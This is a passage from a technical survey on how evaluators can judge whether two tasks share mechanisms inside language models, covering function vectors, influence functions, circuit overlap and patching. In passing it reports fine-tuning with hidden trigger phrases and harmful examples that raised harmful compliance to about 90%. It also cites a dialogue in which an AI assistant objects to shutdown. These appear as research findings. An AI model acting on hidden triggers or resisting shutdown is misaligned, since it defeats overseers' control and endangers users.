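These shares depend on the two thresholds and mostly reflect how well the vectors work overall. The worse a model's average transfer, the more of its pairs fall below 0.40, whatever their cosine. The study's counts, which appear to include each pair once per layer, also imply that between 59% and 90% of all pairs had a cosine above 0.80. Nadaf shuffled the cosines within each task to estimate how many dissociated pairs would occur by chance. The actual number was significantly higher for six of the 12 tasks on the base version of Gemma, for three on its instruction-tuned version, and for at most one on each of the other models. So a high cosine was usually uninformative about transfer, rather than a sign that transfer would be poor.

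A task's vectors can be closely aligned even when the model mostly can't do the task, which is a risk for capability evaluations. Spelling words backwards is the clearest example. On average over the models, a single direction accounted for 80% of the variation among its eight vectors, the highest share of any task, but the vectors' accuracy was below 0.10 on four of the six models and never above 0.40.

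Inspecting a vector or the model's activations did not reliably reveal what the vector could do either. Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its intermediate activations to get word predictions at each layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, function vectors worked even though the correct answer was almost never among the top ten predictions at any layer. With the best wording, for example, a vector made the base version of Llama name the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases. A more powerful probe recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. This is further evidence that a model can have an ability that a readout fails to detect.

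The study is limited as evidence about proxies because all the answers are short, the models are small by current standards, and Nadaf extracted the vectors in only one way. Correlations also tend to be weaker when most of the cosines are high, and vectors for different tasks would presumably vary more. Still, cosine failed on different wordings of one task, which ought to be an easy case.

### Pooling easy and hard tasks

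The function-vector results also show how a correlation can come from the mix of tasks. In an earlier study with three tasks and one model, Nadaf found a correlation of −0.57 between cosine similarity and transfer, but the vectors hardly worked at all for two of the three tasks. The strong negative correlation disappeared with 12 tasks.

Suppose, for example, that an easy task has cosines of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 with transfer accuracies of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and a hard task has cosines of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 with accuracies of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The correlation is exactly 1 within each task but −0.82 over all six pairs, because the hard task has the higher cosines. If the hard task instead has the lower cosines, and accuracy falls as cosine rises within both tasks, the correlation is −1 within each task but can be 0.82 overall.

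This is Simpson's paradox, and a mild form remains in the larger study. On the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the overall correlation was −0.19, but the average correlation within a task was 0.14. An evaluator choosing among proxies needs the correlation within one target, as with the image tasks that Ge and colleagues studied. A measure that only separates easy targets from hard ones would be useless for that choice.

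### Tasks made of several skills

Most tasks that worry evaluators require several skills, and a task embedding averages over them. Suppose a harmless task depends on two skills that use separate groups of parameters, and its embedding is (10, 1). The second entry is small because few examples require the second skill, or because the probe network's predictions on those examples are already confident. A dangerous task that needs only the first skill has the embedding (10, 0), so the plain cosine between the two embeddings is 0.995. A model with only the first skill could fail the harmless task whenever both skills are required, and an evaluator who trusted the cosine would wrongly conclude that the model can't do the dangerous task.

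Task2Vec's normalisation makes the missing skill more visible by turning the vectors into (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), whose cosine is 0.45. It does this by giving small entries more weight, so on real data it would also amplify small differences that are only noise. With or without normalisation, the embedding cannot show which skill decides success. The Fisher information averages the loss's sensitivity over examples, so a skill that matters in one example out of a hundred contributes little, even if success depends on it. Embedding each skill separately would avoid this averaging, but the evaluator would need to know the skills already and have examples of each.

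## Influence functions as a measure of task similarity

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing or reweighting a training example. Researchers can use them to compare two tasks by the data a model learned them from. Statisticians introduced influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

### The formula

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. At this minimum the average gradient is zero. Giving example k a small extra weight ε adds εg_k to the gradient, where g_k is the gradient of that example's loss, so θ is no longer the minimum. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by HΔ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The two changes cancel at Δ = −εH⁻¹g_k, which is the new minimum. The inner product of Δ with the gradient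 of the loss on a test question gives the effect on that question. Per unit of extra weight, the influence is

I(test, k) = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_k.

A negative value means that increasing the example's weight lowers the test loss, although some papers reverse the sign. Each example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing an example corresponds to ε = −1/N.

A model with one parameter shows how good the estimate can be. Suppose the model fits θ to ten numbers with the loss ½(θ − y)². If the numbers average 5, the best θ is 5, and H = 1. If one of the numbers is 14, its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it changes θ by −9/10, to 4.1. Retraining on the other nine numbers gives their average, which is 4.

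The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. In directions where the average loss rises steeply, even a small move makes the model worse on many other examples, so putting extra weight on one training example shifts the parameters only slightly. In nearly flat directions, the parameters move much further. For example, suppose the curvature is 4 along one parameter and 0.25 along another, and the training and test gradients are both (1, 1). Their plain inner product is 2, half of it from each parameter. With the inverse Hessian, it is 1/4 + 1/0.25 = 4.25, and 94% of that comes from the flatter direction.

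### EK-FAC and models with billions of parameters

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, which is too large to compute or invert. For large language models, researchers usually use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead.

EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and uses the fact that the gradient of each weight in a layer is an activation multiplied by an error. If activations and errors vary independently, one matrix for the activations and one for the errors are enough to describe the layer's curvature. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 281 trillion entries with two of about 17 million each. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions these two matrices define, but re-measures the curvature along each direction from the gradients. A small constant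 called damping keeps nearly flat directions from dominating the inverse.

The independence assumption is the same as ignoring the factor ρ in Sweeney's formula for Fisher alignment. In some image models, ignoring ρ was enough to reverse the ranking of task pairs. The eigenvalue correction should reduce this error, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that it did not clearly improve the results in small language models.

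*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the traditional method and much faster.

The study also found that larger models generalised more abstractly. For a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down, the 20 most influential passages for a model with 810 million parameters shared little with it except short strings of words. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. But the abstraction had limits, since influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases in a training passage.

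### From influence profiles to a gradient comparison

We can compare tasks by their influence profiles. The profile of task A lists the influence of each of the N training examples on it, p_A(k) = −g_Aᵀ H⁻¹ g_k, where g_A is the average gradient of the loss on task A. If the profiles of two tasks have a correlation near 1, the training examples that help or harm one task do the same to the other.

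It is possible to work out what this correlation measures. The inner product of the two profiles is

Σ p_A(k) p_B(k) = N · g_Aᵀ H⁻¹ S H⁻¹ g_B,

where S is the average outer product of the training examples' gradients. If H and S are both close to the Fisher matrix F, one factor of F cancels one of the inverses, which leaves N · g_Aᵀ F⁻¹ g_B. The average influence is zero at the minimum because the training gradients average to zero there, so the correlation is

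g_Aᵀ F⁻¹ g_B / √(g_Aᵀ F⁻¹ g_A · g_Bᵀ F⁻¹ g_B).

The individual documents no longer appear in the formula, which is now the cosine between the two tasks' gradients after dividing each direction by the typical size of the training gradients in it. Directions common to all the training data therefore count for little. For example, suppose F has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the task gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their plain cosine is 0.98, but the profile correlation is 0, because the division turns the gradients into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their agreement in the first parameter cancels their disagreement in the second. Centring has a similar effect on activations.

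This result assumes that training reached a minimum, that H is close to F, and that S is close to F. Developers usually stop training a large model well before it reaches a minimum. The second assumption holds almost by design for the profiles that researchers compute, because methods such as EK-FAC use an estimate of F in place of the Hessian. The third is less certain. S uses the words that came next in the training text, but F uses words sampled from the model's predictions, so the two agree only if those predictions match the data well.

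Damping with a constant λ also changes the weight of a direction with Fisher value f, from 1/f to f/(f + λ)². For λ = 1, the weights for f = 100, 1 and 0.01 are 0.0098, 0.25 and 0.0098. The measure then gives little weight to directions that nearly all documents affect and to those that hardly any affect. Some studies also divide each document's influence by the size of its gradient, which changes the weights again.

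The discount could hide a shared skill that an evaluator is looking for. If a dangerous task and its proxy both rely on a skill that most of the training data exercises, such as following a multi-step argument, that skill contributes little to the correlation.

### Slope questions and trivia

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) uses influence profiles to test whether language models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers seen in training. It studies two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring the whole training set for a single question would have taken about as much compute as the original training, so the paper scores a sample of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each.

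Each model answered 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 control questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. The rest were two-step arithmetic problems for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The controls looked like the other questions but contained their own answers, as in "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"

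The researchers measured influence on the probability of the model's own answer, including the steps it wrote out. This requires no answer key, but the profile describes what the model wrote even when it was wrong.

Slope questions shared influential documents. In the smaller model, the profiles of two slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, while the control question about a slope of −22 had an average correlation of only 0.05 with them. The profiles of factual questions were almost uncorrelated, averaging 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger. To allow for superficial similarity, Ruis and colleagues also counted how many pairs of questions within each type were more correlated than any question of that type was with a question that required no reasoning.

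| Type of question (Ruis and colleagues) | Pairs above that level | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35 billion parameters | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7 billion | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, 7 billion | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35 billion | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Factual, 7 billion | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |

They concluded that superficial features mainly explained the correlations for linear equations, which the model also solved less reliably.

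The most influential documents are consistent with this. The top 100 documents included an explanation of how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or code, for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. Answers to reasoning questions usually did not appear in the top 500 documents, whereas answers to factual questions appeared there 55% of the time in the smaller model and 30% in the larger. Some results were odd, such as a document about a lunar eclipse over an island in Kiribati that ranked first for one slope question.

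Formatting accounts for some of the correlation. Two slope questions whose written solutions differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair had the same answer and nearly the same steps, but one solution had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Two factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the name of a housefly's larva, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and ended with a word in quotation marks.

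Such pairs score highly under the formula because nearly identical answers have nearly identical gradients. Their profiles will match even if the estimate of the inverse Hessian is poor, so the most informative result is the low correlation with the control questions.

Comparisons between different types of question matter most for choosing proxies, and these showed little or no correlation. Slope questions and two-step arithmetic both require the model to subtract small numbers correctly. If the model uses the same component for subtraction in both, the profiles did not reveal it. This is expected given the discount on common directions, although the two types also differ in wording and layout.

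The profiles also differed between the two models. The models had 36 questions in common and the same training data, but the average correlation between their profiles for the same question was 0.02. Ruis and colleagues think this is because the larger model relies on very different documents. Errors in the estimates could also contribute to the low correlation. Either way, an evaluator would have to compute the profiles again for each new model.

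### Tests with grammar and facts

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested related ideas, mostly on smaller models. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence functions to show that some fine-tuning data helped with more than one kind of task. Hard mathematics problems and easy coding problems, in particular, improved reasoning in both subjects.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of influence as a measure of task similarity. They trained five language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Their tasks were 15 grammatical phenomena, such as choosing "themselves" over "herself" to match a plural subject. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it directly and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training data.

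Two phenomena from the same grammatical category shared 11.7% of these sentences on average, compared with 5.8% for phenomena from different categories. Two random sets of that size would share about 2.5%. Clustering the phenomena by overlap recovered three of the five categories that contained more than one phenomenon. But the two phenomena about quantifiers shared only 5.0%. Two phenomena from different categories shared an unusually high 14.1%, probably because the test sentences for both contained relative clauses.

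Dai and colleagues then checked the overlap against actual training by removing the influential sentences and retraining from scratch. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 percentage points, on others in the same category by an average of 2.2 points, and on those in different categories by an average of 0.4 points. The overlap therefore reflected a real but weak connection. A model could lose most of what supported its performance on one phenomenon and still do nearly as well on a closely related one, so an evaluator who used one as a proxy for the other would be badly misled.

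For 14 of the 15 phenomena, less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the phenomenon itself. Sindlinger and colleagues studied the same question in GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical feature or fact, retrained the model, and kept the test questions that only the original model answered correctly. They then checked whether the ten most influential sentences for those questions contained the feature or fact.

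The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right feature. The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexive pronouns, although an ordinary keyword search found the pronouns every time. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, worked best on all four grammatical features. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so the inverse Hessian seems to help.

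For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Two unrelated questions about the same city could therefore have similar influence profiles only because they both mention the city.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the most critical assessment in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, later published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of data and tested whether influence functions could match a test question to the training examples of the same kind. They compared three influence methods with a simple search for training examples with similar activations.

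The table shows how often the method's top choice for Llama 2 was of the right kind. In the test with triggers, the training data contained hidden phrases that switched on a particular behaviour.

| Test (Li and colleagues) | Influence methods | Similar activations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
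| Ten grammatical changes | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Five hidden triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. Approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, it is unclear whether fine-tuning has converged, and parameters can change without a corresponding change in behaviour. They consider the last reason the most fundamental.

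Some of these tests are unfair to influence functions because they assume that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the question. The experiments with grammar show that this is often false. The assumption favours activation similarity, since texts of the same kind tend to have similar activations whether or not they influenced the model. The tests also did not include EK-FAC.

The test with 250 examples is harder to dismiss. Llama 2 complied with 0.24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 0.48% after fine-tuning on the benign examples alone, and 90.48% after fine-tuning with the 20 harmful examples mixed in, so the harmful examples clearly caused the change. Picking training examples at random would have found a harmful one 8% of the time, more often than any of the three influence methods did.

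One possible explanation is that the model had fitted the harmful examples better than the benign ones. An example that the model has learned perfectly has a gradient of zero, so the formula estimates its influence on everything as zero, however much the model learned from it. If so, the benign examples would have had larger gradients and could have ranked higher.

Retraining is a more direct test, and its results are better. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and fine-tuned again. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random, 43% when they selected examples by gradient similarity, and 38% when they used EK-FAC influence functions. On a second dataset of 10,000 examples, removing 2,500 gave accuracies of 81%, 79% and 74% respectively. These tests cover only fine-tuning, but they show that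 influence functions can identify examples that matter for accuracy.

### Which counterfactual the formula approximates

Part of the disagreement is about what an influence function should estimate. The derivation above assumes leave-one-out retraining, which means removing an example and retraining the model to a new minimum. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match this poorly in neural networks. Following Bae and others, they treat the formula as an approximation to the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the trained model's parameters adjust when the weight of one example changes, with penalties for changing the model's other predictions and for moving far from the current parameters.

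That reinterpretation answers the objection that the formula fails to predict the results of retraining, but makes the result less useful for explaining where a capability came from. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganisation of the model's representations. The documents that first led the model to develop a fault-finding component might therefore have low influence scores at the end of training.

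Leave-one-out retraining is an unreliable standard. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that its results depend heavily on the randomness of training and that it often misses the effects of groups of examples. The second problem matters when many pages teach the same skill.

Newer estimators track a document's effect through the steps of the training run, a technique called unrolling. Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss has curvature h, and each training step has size η. If a document shifts the parameter at one step, every later step multiplies that shift by 1 − ηh. With ηh = 0.1, only 12% of the shift remains after 20 more steps. The same document would have a much larger effect on the final model if it appeared near the end of training, but the standard formula does not account for this timing.

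SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025) are two such methods. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, they could match actual retraining more closely but don't scale well to many questions. This may matter less for evaluators, because comparing one proxy with one target needs only two gradients. But following a training run requires either records of it, such as saved versions of the model, or the means to repeat it.

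The accuracy of each document's score matters less for comparing tasks than this dispute suggests. The correlation between two profiles depends mainly on whether the tasks' gradients agree after the method discounts common directions. An influence method could measure that agreement well even if it predicts the effect of removing a document poorly. The comparison would still have the usual weaknesses of gradients, including sensitivity to format and a tendency to shrink on tasks the model has mastered.

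### Shared documents without shared components

Two tasks can share training data without sharing components, so even perfectly accurate profiles can be misleading. In the two-unit network, for example, suppose only the output parameters b (for repair) and c (for report) change during training. Half of the web pages about faulty programs correct the fault and describe it, so their target for (b, c) is (1, 1). The other half do neither, so their target is (0, 0). With squared loss, the best values are b = c = 0.5.

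At these values, the first kind of page has the gradient (−0.5, −0.5) and the second has (0.5, 0.5). The repair task has the gradient (−0.5, 0), the report task has (0, −0.5), and the Hessian is the identity matrix. The first kind of page therefore has an influence of −0.25 on both tasks, and the second has 0.25 on both. The two tasks have identical influence profiles, with a correlation of 1, even though they share no units and their gradients are perpendicular.

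The formula with F⁻¹ would give 0 here because S is not close to F. The model's predictions for repair and report are independent, but in the real pages a correction and a description always occur together. So a high profile correlation can arise simply because people tend to write about two things in the same place.

Influence functions can also give almost no weight to a unit that two tasks share. In the one-unit network, the repair and report gradients have a cosine of 0.2 because both tasks depend on a. If nearly all training documents affect a, so that its Fisher value is 100 while those of b and c are 1, the formula predicts a profile correlation of only about 0.002. Intervening on the shared unit would still affect both tasks.

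### Who can compute a profile

A complete influence profile requires the model's parameters, its training data and enough computing power to calculate a gradient for every document. For most leading models, only the developer has all three. Outside researchers can compute profiles for models with public training data, or for data they used in their own fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues did.

An outside evaluator with access only to the parameters could still calculate g_Aᵀ F⁻¹ g_B, since it requires gradients for the two tasks and an estimate of F, but no list of documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated the curvature of their models from 100,000 training documents. Similar public text might work instead, but this would need testing.

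The shortcut does not identify the influential documents, which are the main advantage of influence functions over a plain gradient comparison. As the examples with slopes and quotation marks show, someone who reads these documents can often tell whether two tasks look alike because of a common procedure, the layout of the answers or a repeated name, which a single similarity score cannot show.

The developer's profile also reflects only the training stages it covers. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues both analyzed only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. If a model acquired a skill later, through reinforcement learning on its own attempts at a task, a profile of pretraining documents would not include those attempts.

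## Checking similarity scores by intervening on the model

A perfect correlation between internal measurements does not show that a model needs the same component for two tasks. In the two-unit network, the repair unit h₁ and the report unit h₂ have a correlation of 1 with each other and with both outputs over any mix of faulty and correct programs. Someone who only recorded these numbers could not tell which unit produces the repairs, but could find out by setting h₁ to 0.

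Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence than correlation because the researcher decides what changes. Two tasks might have similar activations just because both involve program code, but that alone would not make both fail when the researcher removes one component.

### Removing, transplanting and freezing components

The simplest way to remove a component is to set its output to 0. This can do too much damage, because later layers may rely on a part of the output that is the same for every input. If a component outputs 10 plus or minus a small amount that depends on the fault, replacing its output with 0 could disrupt tasks that have nothing to do with faults. Researchers therefore often replace the output with its average over many prompts, which removes only the part that varies.

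In activation patching, researchers save a component's output while the model processes one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. For example, they might save an output from "The capital city of Japan is" and insert it when the prompt is only "Japan:". If the model then answers "Tokyo", the output carried information about the task. Researchers can also freeze a component during training, holding its parameters fixed while the rest of the model learns, to see which effects of the training disappear.

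All of these methods need a control, since almost any large disturbance will hurt a model's performance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the 400 connections that seemed most important for a task. Across four models and three tasks, performance fell by 79% to 86%. It also fell by 44% to 67% when they corrupted 400 connections chosen at random, so much of the damage did not depend on which connections they chose.

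The same study compared the parts of a model that fine-tuning changes most with the parts a task depends on. Measured by CKA, the activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. But the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections. An evaluator who looked for a capability where the activations had changed could therefore easily look in the wrong layers.

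### Circuits and the Jaccard index

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and the blocks of neurons between them. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 connections between these components, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have about a million.

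To find a circuit, researchers compare each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer or none. They can patch in the activation from the altered prompt at one connection at a time and measure how the output changes, but this takes a separate run for every connection. Instead, they usually estimate the effect to first order by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the output. They average these estimates over all the examples and keep the highest-scoring connections, often the top 5%.

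They then test the circuit with an actual intervention, patching everything outside it. Let m be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m for the circuit alone − m with everything patched) / (m for the full model − m with everything patched).

If the full model has m = 4, the fully patched model has m = −1 and the circuit alone has m = 3, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. It can exceed 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully patched model.

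The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 70, the index is 70/130, or 0.54. Two random selections of 5% of a model's connections would have an index of about 0.026.

However, random selections are too easy a baseline, as an experiment in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows. The experiment found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for adding two numbers and another for remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit had 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition, so neither circuit worked for the other task. Yet the two shared at least 28% of their connections, which means their index was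 at least 0.16, six times the level for random selections.

That 28% comes from a third circuit, which the researchers found using an equal mix of addition and box problems. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both of the single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 2% to neither. An evaluator who pooled examples of a proxy and a target could therefore find one circuit that accounts for both, even if the model handles them with two mostly separate mechanisms. This did not happen with every pair of tasks and every search method, but when it did, the high faithfulness scores did not reveal it.

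The idea that tasks share components is older than these studies. In 2024, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied the heads that a model uses to identify who receives an object in a sentence. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they found that many of these heads do the same job in a task about the colours of objects. Other researchers found that one group of components helps continue sequences of numerals, number words and months.

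### One task, several mechanisms

A model's accuracy on a task may depend heavily on how the task is posed. On antonyms, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B varied by a factor of four with the style and wording of the prompt. *Shared Lexical Task Representations* investigates whether the model nevertheless uses the same components when the prompt gives an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") and when it gives examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:").

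The study focuses on heads whose outputs describe the task when the logit lens turns them into words. In the capital-city task, some heads produce words such as "cities". A head counted for a prompting style (instructions or examples) if at least one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. Considering only prompts that the model answered correctly, the two styles shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

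The researchers then averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style (instructions or examples), scaled them up and transplanted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered wrongly. Accuracy rose by similar amounts with either style. The transplants recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks these heads are only a small part of the mechanism. Earlier work had found that mostly different heads produce function vectors for instructions and for examples. The 73% figure therefore applies to one class of heads and would be lower for another.

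When the model got a prompt wrong, it usually activated fewer of these heads, and more weakly. Copying in the heads' stronger outputs from successful prompts corrected some of the failures. So a low score can come from a prompt that barely activates a mechanism the model has, which is one reason elicitation matters.

Rai and colleagues changed the tasks more than this and found less sharing. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Two of the tasks were addition and the objects in boxes. In the other two, the model had to complete repeated sequences or finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Variants of the same task differed in one respect, such as having three people instead of two, using the passive voice, or replacing names with labels such as "Person X".

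For each variant of a task, the researchers found a circuit using 600 prompts. They then tested that circuit on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task and compared its performance with that of the circuit found for the other variant. If the transferred circuit did worse by more than the sampling noise, they counted the transfer as a failure.

| Task (Rai and colleagues) | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
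|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the pairs. But the box task supplies three quarters of all the pairs, and many of those pairs share circuits, so the totals mostly describe that one task. Some failures were slight, since the median noise level was only 5.6 percentage points, but others were severe. One severe failure came from prompts that list eight objects and their boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though most people would call these the same task.

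The Jaccard index would not have predicted most of the failures. Its median was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transferred, 0.55 where only one did, and 0.45 where neither did. Closely aligned function vectors also often failed to transfer between wordings of the same task.

### One-way transfer

In 86 of the 136 pairs, one variant's circuit worked on the other variant, but not vice versa. For example, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit from a group of three-number addition problems also worked on two-number problems, but the circuit from a group of two-number problems did not work on three-number ones.

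Rai and colleagues suggest two interpretations of such cases. One is that the first mechanism contains the second. For example, adding three numbers might use everything that adding two does, plus a component that keeps a running total. The circuit for adding three numbers would then have all the parts needed to add two, but the circuit for adding two would lack the running total.

The other reading is that the mechanisms only partly overlap, since transfer can work in one direction even when neither mechanism contains the other. Suppose task A depends equally on components p, q and r, while task B gets 50% of its performance from q, 47% from r and 3% from s. The circuit for A lacks s but still recovers 97% of the performance on B, and the missing 3% is within the noise. The circuit for B lacks p, so it loses a third of the performance on A.

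The difference matters to an evaluator, because failure on a proxy counts against the target only if the target needs everything the proxy needs.

The overlap figures can't be used to tell which reading is correct. Every circuit in this comparison had the same size, 5% of the model's connections, and if two sets of equal size differ, neither can contain the other. With an index of 0.55, each circuit includes 71% of the other. Containment could still hold among the connections that contribute most to performance. To test this, researchers could remove s from the full model and measure performance on task B with enough prompts to detect a loss of 3%. A loss would mean that B uses something that A's circuit lacks.

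### One component, several roles

Two tasks may also use the same component for different purposes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 of layer 16 produces words about cities when the task is to name a capital, and words about companies when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. On programming problems, head 13 of layer 9 produces "Python" or "JavaScript", depending on the language. A list of active heads would include these heads for both tasks without showing that their outputs differ.

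*Shared Lexical Task Representations* shows why it matters to check similarity scores by intervening on the model. Naming a country's currency and naming its capital use some of the same attention heads. But inserting those heads' outputs from currency prompts into prompts for capitals did not raise accuracy the way outputs from the capital-city task did.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (October 2026) follow such changes of role more closely. They gave five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters three facts about a small network of points: whether A links to B, B to C, and A to C. In one task, the models had to say whether the path from A through B to C exists, and in another, whether A links directly to C. Only the question changed, so differences in the facts could not explain the results.

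The researchers nudged the output of one head and measured how much a later component responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, when the question was about the direct link, the same nudge to an early head had more than twice the effect on one later head and about a fifth less effect on the residual stream near the end of the model. The connections between the same components therefore differed in strength between the two tasks, even though the model's parameters had not changed.

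Mohapatra and Bassett switched the task in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B without changing the prompt. They took the average difference in early activations between prompts that ask about fact 1 and prompts that ask about fact 2, and added it to the activations on a prompt that asked about fact 1. They also made the opposite change. On all 512 prompts where the two questions have different answers, each model gave the answer to the question that was not in the prompt. Random changes to the activations did not change any answers.

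Two later heads in each model, which the researchers had chosen in advance, then responded to a different fact. The researchers measured this by changing one fact at a time and calculating what share of the variation in a head's output came from each. When they switched the task from fact 1 to fact 2, fact 2's share rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma's two heads and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen's. Most other heads in the later layers shifted in the same direction.

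Mohapatra and Bassett also report that changing the task alters how components influence one another more than how much each matters for the answer. The evidence for this is weaker, because the comparison covered only three heads and one point in the residual stream, and that point dominated the measure of importance. When only the three heads are counted, influence changed more in two models and importance changed more in the other two.

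These experiments show that an evaluator can't infer that a model uses the same mechanism for a proxy and a target just because the two share a name, such as "finding vulnerabilities". The same heads can also be active in both tasks but do different things in each.

### Shared components and damage from fine-tuning

If two tasks share components, training on one should affect the other, but the amount of sharing does not determine whether the effect is good or bad. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used two datasets for each of three tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. After fine-tuning a model on one dataset, they tested it on the others. They defined overlap as the percentage of the 400 top-ranked items that two tasks share, so an overlap of 40% corresponds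 to a Jaccard index of 0.25.

In 24 pairs, the two datasets were of different types, and fine-tuning on one usually made the model worse at the other. Li and colleagues report that pairs with more overlap suffered more damage in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small. They attribute this to training adapting the shared components to one task and making them less suitable for the other.

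The results for individual pairs, listed in an appendix, do not fully support this. If every listed change is a loss, the correlation between overlap and damage is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.06 for GPT-2 Small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the pair with the greatest damage, a loss of 88%, had the smallest overlap, at 3.5%. The link therefore seems to hold in some of these models and not in others.

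Performance can also improve with similar amounts of overlap. Training GPT-2 Small on Yelp reviews made it 47% better at judging film reviews, with an overlap of 45%, but 23% worse at one of the translation datasets, with an overlap of 43%. Like Fisher alignment, the overlap has no sign, so we can't use it to tell whether training on one task will help or interfere with another.

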